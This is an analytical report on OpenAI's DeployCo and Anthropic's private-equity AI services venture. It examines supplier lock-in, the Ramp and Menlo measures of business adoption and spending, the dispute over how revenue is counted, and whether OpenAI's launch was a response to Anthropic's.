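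CGI's best argument is that it is a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has less reason than Ode or DeployCo to prefer either developer's models. Its experience is less distinctive, since experienced consultants can change jobs. Tomoro co-founder Ash Garner, for example, had led generative AI work for European banks at Accenture. The newer firms say they work faster and have staff who understand the technology better. Goodenough told CRN that demand was great enough for both kinds of firm.

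### Whether the owner chooses the supplier

An owner that has invested in an AI supplier might limit its portfolio companies' choice of supplier. Neither developer's announcement mentions a rule that portfolio companies must hire the venture their owner invested in, and Brookfield's executives told shareholders that Brookfield's companies would use whatever tools suit them. Goldman Sachs invested in both ventures, so it has little reason to insist on either.

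Owners do give orders about AI, but the known examples, such as Vista's demand for AI goals, only require companies to use it. According to Bain & Company, Vista also has in-house specialists who help its companies and a council where their chief executives share what they have learned. None of this obliges a company to buy from a particular developer.

But an owner can have a lot of influence without making a rule. Private equity firms usually control the boards of the companies they buy and can replace the management. Lichtenberg cites an earlier Fortune report that 85% of buyers now consider the use of AI in a company's finance department when they value the company, so managers are under pressure to show some use of it before a sale. A finance chief under that pressure could run a competition among five suppliers, or could call the one whose contact details the owner has already sent.

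Whether the owner gains from this depends on the amounts involved. Suppose a company wholly owned by Blackstone pays Ode $3 million for a job that a rival would do equally well for $2.5 million (these figures are invented). If Ode makes a 20% profit, it earns $600,000, and Blackstone's share of roughly a fifth is about $120,000. But Blackstone also loses $500,000 because its company overpaid. In this example, Blackstone would do better to tell the company's managers to compare suppliers.

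The calculation changes if Ode's owners hope to sell it. Buyers often value a fast-growing company at a multiple of its revenue. At five times revenue, the $3 million contract would add $15 million to Ode's price and $3 million to the value of Blackstone's stake, far more than the overpayment. Blackstone also owns Anthropic shares, and the loss and the gain may fall on different Blackstone funds with different investors. The objection is therefore serious for Ode, even without any rule.

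DeployCo's private equity investors have a weaker incentive to bring it contracts. They reportedly have a guaranteed minimum return and a cap on their profits, so an extra contract benefits them only if DeployCo is earning more than the minimum and less than the cap. Consultancies also own part of DeployCo, which can create a conflict of interest. A company that hires McKinsey to help it choose an AI supplier is taking advice from a part-owner of one of the candidates, and should at least ask how McKinsey handles that.

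### The cost of switching

Matt Kropp of BCG told Reuters in March that switching to a competitor becomes much harder once a company has built a customised AI model into its systems. Reuters listed "customer stickiness" among the benefits that OpenAI and Anthropic could expect from private equity partnerships. BCG sells advice on these decisions and is one of OpenAI's partners, but Kropp's warning to customers about switching hardly helps OpenAI.

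How hard it would be for a customer to switch developers depends on which parts of its system it would have to rebuild. Suppose a regional bank has a tool that reads loan applications and flags missing documents. The tool's connections to the bank's records and its rules about who may approve a loan would work with another developer's model. The written instructions would need changes, because models respond differently to the same wording. If the engineers used features that belong to one developer, such as OpenAI's Frontier platform or the skills that Casper writes for Claude, the bank might have to replace them. It would then have to test the whole tool again before using it on real applications.

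Customers might want to switch for reasons other than a model's quality. In August, according to Parekh, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of business customers' data on its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to help it catch attacks spread over several requests. It admitted the decision would be unpopular and commercially risky. Meanwhile, OpenAI was previewing a way to look for misuse without keeping customers' data. A hospital group that had promised its patients that no outside company would store their records might have had to move to a weaker Claude model or a different developer.

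Ode's contracts offer some protection. Le Fil IA reports that most of Ode's customers own the software it builds for them and can keep using it, or even resell it, without paying royalties. LogicGate, for example, has full rights to its agent and is selling it to other businesses. A customer who owns its software can also hire another firm to adapt it. But the customer doesn't own the model, so someone still has to pay for Claude as long as the agent runs on it.

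Ode's engineers can also use rivals' models where Claude falls short, and Frontier can run other companies' agents. But using several suppliers doesn't by itself make switching easy. A bank that uses Claude to read loan applications and a Google model to read handwriting would have to rebuild part of its system to drop either one. To switch easily, it would need each part to work with more than one model.

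The developers' frequent model changes may make that easier, because customers already have to adapt their systems to them. To keep up, a bank needs good test cases and people who know how to run them, and it could use the same tests on a rival's model. Kropp's warning applies most strongly to a company that relies on its supplier for both the tests and the people. Engineers from Ode or DeployCo are unlikely to suggest testing a competitor's model, but a cautious customer could ask them to do it before they leave and to write down what breaks.

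## Whether Anthropic led OpenAI in business use

When OpenAI launched DeployCo on 11 May 2026, Anthropic was very probably earning more from businesses than OpenAI was. It is less certain that more businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI, although that was the claim that made headlines that week.

The two claims rest on different measures. The share of businesses that pay a developer shows how widely its products have spread, but a firm with a single $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. The share of spending corrects for this, but a few heavy users can dominate it. Revenue covers all of a developer's customers worldwide, but it includes consumers, and OpenAI and Anthropic calculate it differently.

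Suppose ten businesses each pay OpenAI $20 a month. Five of them also pay Anthropic $20 a month, and another of the ten pays Anthropic $50,000 a month because its programmers use Claude all day. OpenAI has ten customers to Anthropic's six, but it receives less than half a percent of what the businesses pay the two companies.

### How Ramp counts customers

The figures for the share of businesses that pay come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software to American companies. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the monthly Ramp AI Index, which covered more than 50,000 businesses in May, according to VentureBeat (2026). Ramp identifies AI purchases from merchants' names and the details on receipts and bills, and counts any payment to a developer during the month as adoption. Ramp (2026) says the results probably understate AI use because they miss employees who use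 free tools or pay for their own accounts.

OpenAI was far ahead until recently. In October 2025, 35.8% of businesses used OpenAI and 14.3% used Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. The gap then narrowed quickly, which VentureBeat attributes largely to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, published on 11 April 2026, put OpenAI at 35.2% and Anthropic at 30.6% in March. Anthropic had gained more than six percentage points in a month, and Ramp predicted that it would overtake OpenAI within two months.

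The next release, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), showed Anthropic ahead in April by 34.4% to 32.3%. Ramp wrote that Anthropic had risen "3.8%" and OpenAI had fallen "2.9%", but it meant percentage points, since Anthropic rose from 30.6% to 34.4% and OpenAI fell from 35.2% to 32.3%.

VentureBeat reported that Ramp published these figures on a Tuesday, which was 12 May, the day after OpenAI launched DeployCo. On launch day, OpenAI still led by 4.6 points in the latest published index. Latin Post wrote that OpenAI disputed the new figures and then launched the company, but that order is wrong unless OpenAI saw the figures before they were published.

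### When Anthropic took the lead

A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (9 June 2026) used data from more than 70,000 businesses and a new way of tracking payments meant to "better capture enterprise spend on OpenAI and Anthropic." It found that 41% of businesses paid Anthropic in May and 39.5% paid OpenAI.

These numbers are not comparable with the ones released for April. Ramp's post reported that OpenAI slipped by 0.1 points in a month and Anthropic rose by 2.5, whereas a direct comparison of the two releases would show OpenAI gaining seven points. Based on the reported changes, the comparable April figures would be about 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic.

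On the newer and probably better method, OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April, and Anthropic overtook it in May. Ramp didn't point this out and described Anthropic as "remaining the leader", which is true only if April's figures come from the old method. This reconstruction depends on Ramp having calculated the changes entirely on the new method, but it is hard to see how else Ramp could have got them, since adding 2.5 points to the old 34.4% gives 36.9%.

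Whichever month Anthropic took the lead, it has stayed ahead since. The table's July figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and the October figures from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Old | 30.6% | 35.2% | OpenAI by 4.6 points |
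| April | Old | 34.4% | 32.3% | Anthropic by 2.1 |
| April | New (worked out from May) | 38.5% | 39.6% | OpenAI by 1.1 |
| May | New | 41.0% | 39.5% | Anthropic by 1.5 |
| July | New | 43.5% | 39.7% | Anthropic by 3.8 |
| August | New | 43.8% | 39.8% | Anthropic by 4.0 |
| October | New | 44.8% | 40.6% | Anthropic by 4.2 |

Ramp also revises its figures for individual months. It later lowered its August figures for both developers by about 0.3 points, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

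### Who is in the sample

Ramp's customers are much more likely to use AI than American businesses in general. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the index with a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey from early May, in which 19.8% of businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks. In April, 50.6% of Ramp's customers had paid for AI. The Census question covers a shorter period, but it also includes free tools, so most of the gap probably comes from the kind of company that uses Ramp. Benaich also points out that a payment doesn't prove anyone is using the product.

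Many of these companies are in technology, where Anthropic does best. Kharazian told TechCrunch that Anthropic had already been leading in finance, technology and professional services, while OpenAI still led among other firms by a shrinking margin (*Anthropic now has more business customers than OpenAI, according to Ramp data*, 2026). A sample with more hospitals and manufacturers might have kept OpenAI in front for longer. Anthropic said its services venture was for these kinds of customers, so the venture was aimed partly at businesses where Anthropic was behind.

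An OpenAI spokesperson raised a different objection in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, saying that the company was transforming businesses on a large scale and that "these are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card." As a description of Ramp's method, this is wrong because the index includes invoices, which Ramp says account for most of the money its customers pay through its system.

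OpenAI was still right that the index misses many large deals. A multinational bank is unlikely to pay its bills through Ramp. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, notes that the data exclude big companies that use other expense systems, such as American Express. But the index misses Anthropic's large deals too. Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026).

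Some evidence suggests that larger companies preferred OpenAI, at least until early 2026. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a report on Andreessen Horowitz's survey of such companies, found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on AI models. Data from the research firm Yipit on about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies showed that roughly 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, though it also reported that Anthropic was gaining faster than any other leading developer. Its respondents spoke of 2026 as the future, so the survey cannot show who was ahead by May.

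### Customers who pay both

Many businesses paid for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the word "overtook" does not necessarily mean that businesses were leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of the businesses paying either developer paid both. If that figure applies to April, then out of every 1,000 businesses on Ramp, about 228 paid both developers, 116 paid only Anthropic, 95 paid only OpenAI, and 561 paid neither, which gives Anthropic a lead of 21 businesses.

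Kharazian was also cautious about the lead, and gave three reasons in the May release. First, Anthropic charges by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), so it earns more when customers use expensive models for work that cheaper ones could do. Uber had already spent its whole AI budget for 2026. Kharazian acknowledged that OpenAI has the same incentive, but the other two problems were specific to Anthropic. Second, Claude had become less reliable, with frequent outages and usage limits, because Anthropic was short of computing power. Third, a recent update would triple the cost of any request that included an image. Meanwhile, OpenAI's Codex could do the same coding work for less, and switching to it was easy.

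Despite these problems, Anthropic still led in customers six months later. Kharazian was more clearly right about price. Businesses were slow to pay for Anthropic's Fable 5, which Ramp called the best model ever to reach the market. A month after its release, it made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic, while OpenAI's cheaper flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI.

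### Who gets more of the money

The number of customers is a poor guide to sales, because a few customers spend far more than the rest. Kharazian estimated in November that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two developers' revenue. Most of that 1% are venture-backed startups in technology, finance and technical services. The median business on Ramp that paid for AI spent about $16 per employee in October, while the top 1% spent about $10,200.

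The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures publishes the best-known estimates of AI developers' market share by spending, measured by how much businesses spend on using their models through APIs. According to its report *2026* (2026), published on 3 November, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. If these estimates are right, Anthropic was well ahead in this market before either services company existed.

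They also show that OpenAI was growing fast. Menlo estimates that business spending on all kinds of AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, OpenAI's API sales to businesses rose about sixfold. But Anthropic had grown even faster in this market.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the report's web page opens with a message congratulating Anthropic on its share sale. Menlo gains if people see Anthropic as the market leader, so its estimates need independent support. They also leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, which are an important part of what businesses buy from OpenAI.

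Ramp can offer some of that support, because it tracks token spending for customers who use one of its products. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of that spending and OpenAI 35.1%, which is close to Menlo's split. But four weeks earlier the shares were 51.3% and 44.2%. Comparing the two weeks would suggest that spending on Anthropic rose by 28% and spending on OpenAI fell by about 14%, yet Kharazian's figures for the whole of October show token spending up 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI. A single week is evidently too noisy to rely on, and Ramp warns that the sample isn't representative of its customers' total AI spending. Anthropic was ahead in both weeks, but the size of its lead is unclear.

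In August, several outlets reported that OpenAI was catching up. They relied on a 20 August post in which Kharazian wrote that OpenAI was now growing faster than Anthropic. According to KOCPC (2026), which quotes the post, business spending on OpenAI rose 82% from the previous quarter, and spending on Anthropic rose 76%. Kharazian credited GPT-5.6 Sol for the faster growth.

This report was about growth in spending. Anthropic's lead in the number of customers was slightly larger in August than in July. A company can also grow faster than its rival and still fall further behind in dollars. If businesses had been spending $100 on Anthropic for every $60 on OpenAI, those growth rates would raise the amounts to $176 and $109. OpenAI's share of the total would rise by less than a percentage point, and the gap would widen from $40 to $67.

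### Revenue in the spring of 2026

The strongest evidence that Anthropic was ahead comes from the developers' own sales. In the spring, journalists mostly reported these as annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. A company that takes in $2.5 billion in a month has a run rate of $30 billion, even if it earned far less in earlier months.

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion at the end of February, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, which relayed a report by The Information. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that businesses accounted for more than 40% of revenue. At that share, OpenAI would make about $10 billion a year from businesses.

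Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $30 billion by early April, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI exec reveals new strategy in leaked memo*. PitchBook later put the share from businesses at 80%, which would be about $24 billion, more than twice OpenAI's business revenue.

Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported on 13 April that Dresser had called Anthropic's $30 billion run rate "inflated" in an internal memo. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI thought the figure was about $8 billion too high. Subtracting that would leave Anthropic at about $22 billion, just below the roughly $24 billion Gizmodo gave for OpenAI.

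The disagreement is about how to count sales through cloud providers. Many businesses buy Claude from Amazon or Google, and OpenAI's models from Microsoft, because they already rent computers from those companies. When a customer spends $1 this way, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and treats the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only what it receives, about 20 cents in an example from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

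Both methods are legitimate. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller and the cloud provider its agent. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and how they argue their case to the regulator.

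An $8 billion difference is much harder to explain. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to OpenAI's method would lower the company's revenue by only 6% to 10%, which on $30 billion is $1.8 billion to $3 billion. OpenAI's estimate is more than a quarter of the total. If cloud providers kept a quarter of each sale, they would have to sell $32 billion of Claude, more than all of Anthropic's revenue, to account for the difference. If they kept half, more than half of Anthropic's sales would have to go through them. That isn't impossible, but Dresser had an interest in a high estimate, and Axios' source may have had an interest in a low one.

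Even if Dresser was right about the whole $8 billion, Anthropic would still have had about $17.6 billion a year from businesses, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Dresser's correction puts OpenAI back in front only if the comparison also includes the millions of people who pay for ChatGPT themselves.

### Revenue since the launches

Anthropic soon led in total revenue too, whichever side of that dispute was right. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August, up 35% from the end of June, when it was therefore roughly $30 billion. Cutting Anthropic's May figure by the proportion Dresser claimed still leaves more than $34 billion.

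OpenAI's business sales were also growing quickly. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. OpenAI had expected to reach that point at the end of the year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that OpenAI tripled its run rate in a year, which is impressive but much slower than Anthropic's growth from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months.

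The third-quarter figures are better because they show revenue for three full months. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing of 2 November. OpenAI's was $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. If businesses still provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue, they paid it about $13.6 billion, compared with a little over $5 billion for OpenAI. The cloud adjustment would narrow that gap but still leave a large one.

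Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth did slow, from about 144% in one quarter to about 47% in the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects it to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Those growth rates imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The run rates reported in the spring suggest that its monthly revenue rose from about $0.75 billion to $2.5 billion over three months, which would add up to roughly the same first-quarter total. The reported annual run rate of $30 billion was therefore consistent with what Anthropic later disclosed, although both figures use its way of counting cloud sales.

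OpenAI's run rates for the same months suggest revenue of about $6 billion in the first quarter, so it was still the bigger company over the whole quarter. But only about $2.4 billion of that would have come from businesses, compared with about $3.8 billion at Anthropic, or $2.8 billion after the full correction that Dresser wanted. Anthropic was therefore probably already selling more to businesses in March, when both companies were in talks with private equity firms.

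## Whether OpenAI's launch was a response to Anthropic's

People who call DeployCo a response to Anthropic could mean several things. They could mean only that OpenAI announced its company second, which is true, since Anthropic's announcement came on 4 May and OpenAI's on 11 May. They could also mean that Anthropic's announcement caused OpenAI to set up DeployCo, which is believable only if OpenAI had no serious plan before 4 May. Or they could mean that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic's private talks with investors, months earlier. Showing this would require evidence that Anthropic's talks began first and that OpenAI had heard about them.

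The last possibility is that Anthropic's growing sales to businesses pushed OpenAI to launch the Deployment Company, regardless of what OpenAI knew about Anthropic's venture. The best evidence would be what OpenAI's executives said while they were deciding, along with some reason to think they would have decided differently if Anthropic had been selling poorly to businesses.

### The plans before May

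The Decoder's *OpenAI's biggest problem may not be building AI* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said in March that OpenAI had been preparing with investors and partners since December 2025, the earliest date for its effort. Anthropic's starting date is less clear. Axios wrote on 17 March that Anthropic's talks with private equity firms had begun "several months ago", before its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of Claude.

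Neither plan was public until Wednesday 11 March, when The Information reported that Anthropic was talking to a group of firms including Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Reuters, which relayed the story, wrote that the partners had in mind a consulting business modelled on Palantir's, and that the Pentagon dispute had temporarily disrupted the talks.

OpenAI's plan became public the following Monday, 16 March. In Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026), four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI was in advanced talks with TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield, the four firms that would lead the deal in May. Bloomberg, citing its own sources, also reported the talks that day, with a pre-money valuation of roughly $10 billion and an investment of about $4 billion. Simo then confirmed part of the story in a social media post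 that described the venture as "building a deployment arm". Bloomberg noted that the post did not directly address the participants, financing or valuation.

A day later, a source told Axios that the new company would probably be a majority-owned subsidiary of OpenAI, staffed by forward deployed engineers, with the private equity firms as minority investors and first customers. That description closely matches what OpenAI launched eight weeks later. Anthropic's venture was less settled. Axios wrote that it might be more of a joint venture but that the parties had made no final decisions, and on 7 April The Next Web reported that they still had not agreed final terms or announced a timeline.

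OpenAI spent those weeks recruiting investors and staff. On 23 March, Reuters reported that OpenAI was offering private equity firms better terms than Anthropic was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported on 3 April that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's longtime chief operating officer, was moving to a new job, and that overseeing the venture would be one of his main tasks. By 22 April, according to the Financial Times, the venture was called DeployCo inside OpenAI, Lightcap was managing it, and it had started to hire its own staff. The newspaper's sources expected the funding round to close in early May.

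TPG (2026), DeployCo's lead investor, appears to have hinted at the deal on its quarterly call with analysts on Friday 1 May, three days before Anthropic announced anything. Chief executive Jon Winkelried said TPG would "probably" form partnerships with a select group of the large AI developers, and that people who know how to install AI were the scarce resource. Todd Sisitsky, the firm's president, mentioned further AI investments that TPG had been "doing a lot of work on" and that would go into its Capital and Hybrid funds. He was very likely talking about DeployCo, among other deals, because TPG (2026) said on its next call, in August, that its money for DeployCo had come from three of its strategies, including TPG Capital and Hybrid Solutions.

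### The announcement of 4 May

Anthropic's announcement on 4 May cannot have prompted OpenAI to set up DeployCo, because Simo had publicly confirmed the deployment arm on 16 March. The press had also reported the lead investors, the approximate amount and the valuation seven weeks before the announcement, though most of those details came from anonymous sources. Axios reported on 4 May that OpenAI had already raised the money, so it did not have to rush to find it afterwards.

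Anthropic's announcement may still have made OpenAI launch a little sooner than it had intended. OpenAI has not explained why it chose 11 May, but it had two reasons unrelated to Anthropic to launch at about that time. The Financial Times had reported in April that the funding round would close in early May, so OpenAI seems to have raised the money on schedule and announced it a week later. OpenAI also had an agreement to buy Tomoro, an engineering firm, which it announced together with the new company. Without Tomoro, it would have launched a services business with few engineers of its own.

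A buyer normally spends weeks or months examining a firm of 150 people before it signs, so OpenAI was almost certainly negotiating with Tomoro before 4 May. If the Tomoro deal determined the launch date, OpenAI was waiting for the two sides to sign, not for the purchase to close, which still needed regulators' approval. By the launch, there was also little left to keep secret, because Brookfield's executives had described their investment in DeployCo to shareholders on 8 May.

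The only sign that OpenAI hurried is slight. Axios reported on 5 May that OpenAI would announce the deal later in the month, and OpenAI announced it six days later, a bit earlier than "later in the month" would suggest.

There is at least as much reason to suspect that Anthropic hurried. It announced a company with no name and no publicly identified chief executive, and news that it had bought an engineering team came only on 21 May, whereas DeployCo launched with a name, a chief technology officer and an agreement to buy a team. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI expected to close its round in early May, so Anthropic could have known this when it announced first, on 4 May.

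However, no one has reported that Anthropic changed its date. A simpler explanation is that The Wall Street Journal had published the main facts about Anthropic's venture the day before, so the partners had little reason to wait. The suspicion mainly shows that the order of the two announcements can prove little. On the day DeployCo launched, a week after Anthropic had announced a similar company, The Next Web treated "Anthropic's response" to DeployCo as the interesting thing to watch for.

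### Who began talking to investors first

Anthropic's private talks could have given OpenAI the idea only if they began before OpenAI's preparations. The two known dates are too close and too vague to show which began first. If "several months" before 17 March means three, Anthropic's talks began in mid-December, at about the same time as OpenAI's preparations or slightly later. If it means five, they began in mid-October, well before OpenAI's preparations.

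OpenAI's date is also uncertain. The Decoder was paraphrasing Simo, and "investors and partners" could include the consulting firms that joined OpenAI's Frontier Alliances in February, so OpenAI may have been talking to consultants in December and to private equity firms only later. Simo also had a reason to give an early date. The Information had revealed Anthropic's plan five days earlier, and OpenAI would not have wanted to look as if it had only just thought of the same thing.

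Even so, OpenAI must have started well before 11 March, because no company finds four lead investors and agrees on a valuation with them in five days. The published story about Anthropic therefore didn't prompt OpenAI's venture. Anthropic's talks could have prompted it only if OpenAI heard about them privately.

That is quite plausible, because the two developers were approaching the same small group of firms. According to Reuters, at least two private equity firms, including Thoma Bravo, decided against joining either venture, so they evidently knew about both. TPG owned shares in both developers. Investors usually reveal that a competitor has made them a better offer, even though confidentiality agreements normally forbid them to pass on what they learn in such talks.

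Anthropic may just as easily have heard about OpenAI's plans, though. And even if OpenAI knew about Anthropic's talks by February or March, it may not have known in December, when it says its own preparations began.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed the other to come up with the basic idea. The Financial Times noted that the venture firms General Catalyst, Thrive Capital and Lightspeed, as well as Jeff Bezos's AI startup Project Prometheus, had bought or were planning to buy companies to install AI in them. Private equity firms already owned thousands of companies, so asking them for help was a natural next step for the two AI developers.

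Anthropic's talks may therefore have prompted OpenAI's, but there is no good evidence that they did. The dates of OpenAI's first meeting with TPG and Anthropic's first meeting with Blackstone would make the question easy to answer, but none of the firms has published them. On its August call, TPG gave its reasons for investing in DeployCo but did not say when the discussions began.

### What OpenAI's executives said about Anthropic

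The most direct evidence that Anthropic's success mattered to OpenAI comes from Simo. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Simo outlined a change of strategy at a company-wide meeting and that executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call". Simo told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* adds that Simo wanted the company to "nail productivity", and dates the Journal's report to 16 March, the day Simo confirmed the deployment arm. The executive who spoke publicly for the venture was therefore also telling staff to focus on the market where Anthropic was gaining.

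But Simo was explaining why OpenAI would cut lower-priority projects to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. None of the reported remarks mentions a services company. If preparations for DeployCo really began in December, the remarks came about three months later, too late to explain why OpenAI started. Executives may well have worried about Anthropic for some time before telling the whole staff, although "wake-up call" suggests the worry was fairly new.

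The evidence available to OpenAI in December was mixed. Ramp's figures for October 2025 showed more than twice as many businesses paying OpenAI as paying Anthropic, but Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses were already spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's through APIs. Anthropic's earlier lead among programmers could have led OpenAI to begin preparations in 2025, but its most dramatic growth cannot have done so because it came in 2026.

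In an article that appears to date from early 2026, The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invited Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, and other executives to a lavish dinner in San Francisco and told them that OpenAI could meet all their AI needs. According to the headline, OpenAI aimed to lure businesses from Anthropic. But the pitch described in the article was for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and models that automate workflows, which OpenAI could sell without setting up a services company.

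Two later sources connect the rivalry to DeployCo itself. One is the April Financial Times article, which included the unattributed line about beating Anthropic. The only insider the newspaper quoted on how DeployCo would make money did not mention Anthropic. This person said the company "generates revenue by being the best in the world at AI deployment" and would be very valuable if businesses were only beginning to adopt AI.

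The other source is the April memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, disputed Anthropic's revenue. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products*, Dresser also attacked Anthropic over its shortage of computing power, but presented DeployCo as a way to help companies that struggle to roll out AI on a large scale. Her reasoning still hints at the rivalry. She wrote that when customers integrate OpenAI's products more deeply they adopt more of them, which "makes us harder to replace", and OpenAI would worry less about being replaced if it had no strong competitor.

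### OpenAI's other reasons

OpenAI had already built up an in-house team of forward deployed engineers while it still had far more paying business customers than Anthropic. By March, demand for Frontier, its platform for AI agents, exceeded what the company could deliver, according to comments by Simo reported in The Decoder. Simo said OpenAI wanted to close the gap by putting its own engineers inside customers' organisations. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expand its services team even if it had no competitors.

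Simo was also advertising Frontier. In the same post, she claimed that more than a million companies used OpenAI's products. But the investors described the problem in much the same way. In TPG's *Bloomberg Deals*, TPG partner David Trujillo says that the models have progressed "far beyond enterprise's ability to know how to use them just yet". Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm* reports that Trujillo also pointed to growing demand from the managers of TPG's portfolio companies. According to TPG, DeployCo had begun work by August at one of those companies, Conservice, which manages utilities and wanted to automate bill intake.

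TPG can speak reliably about what its companies need, but it is a poor source on whether OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. It owns shares in both, so it has little to gain from describing one as attacking the other.

The planned share sale is a weaker explanation, because moving deployment costs into a separate company would do less for OpenAI's accounts than for Anthropic's. OpenAI also kept building the company after the share sale had become less urgent. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* on 25 June that OpenAI was looking at 2027 for the sale, and OpenAI still announced the Northslope purchase in July. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* later reported that Altman had said the sale would not happen in 2026. This does not rule out the share sale as a motive in the winter, when OpenAI may still have expected to go public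 within the year.

Other technology companies have since made similar plans. 赵 mentions that Microsoft and Amazon had both announced programmes for forward deployed engineers by the end of July. They may have been copying OpenAI and Anthropic, but they may also have had the same trouble getting customers to use what they sell.

### What the rivalry probably changed

OpenAI would very probably have expanded its services work without Anthropic. It is less clear that it would have created a separate company with 19 outside partners, because it could have hired more engineers itself and did not need the partners' cash. According to DIGITIMES Asia's *OpenAI, Anthropic race to lock in enterprise AI deals*, OpenAI had recently raised $122 billion, about 30 times what DeployCo raised.

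The investors offered OpenAI a quick way to reach customers. Speed matters more when a competitor is after the same customers and those customers would find it hard to switch suppliers later. Anthropic's success could therefore help explain why OpenAI brought in investors instead of just expanding gradually, although no one at OpenAI has said so publicly.

The rivalry shows most clearly in the terms OpenAI offered while both developers were seeking investment from buyout firms. OpenAI may have been generous partly because it wanted to keep control of the Deployment Company, but investors who could go to Anthropic instead were better placed to ask for more.

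The competition had less effect on who could invest. The lead investors were in separate groups, and Blackstone already owned a large stake in Anthropic. But Axios found that Goldman Sachs had backed both ventures, and TPG led OpenAI's while it held Anthropic shares. Trujillo said TPG's portfolio companies could still use other AI providers. If OpenAI had created DeployCo mainly to shut Anthropic out, it would probably have pressed its partners for exclusivity, but neither Goldman nor TPG seems to have agreed to any.

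Anthropic's success was therefore probably one of several reasons for DeployCo. It gave OpenAI a reason to move faster and offer investors more, but OpenAI already had the engineers and the customers who wanted them.
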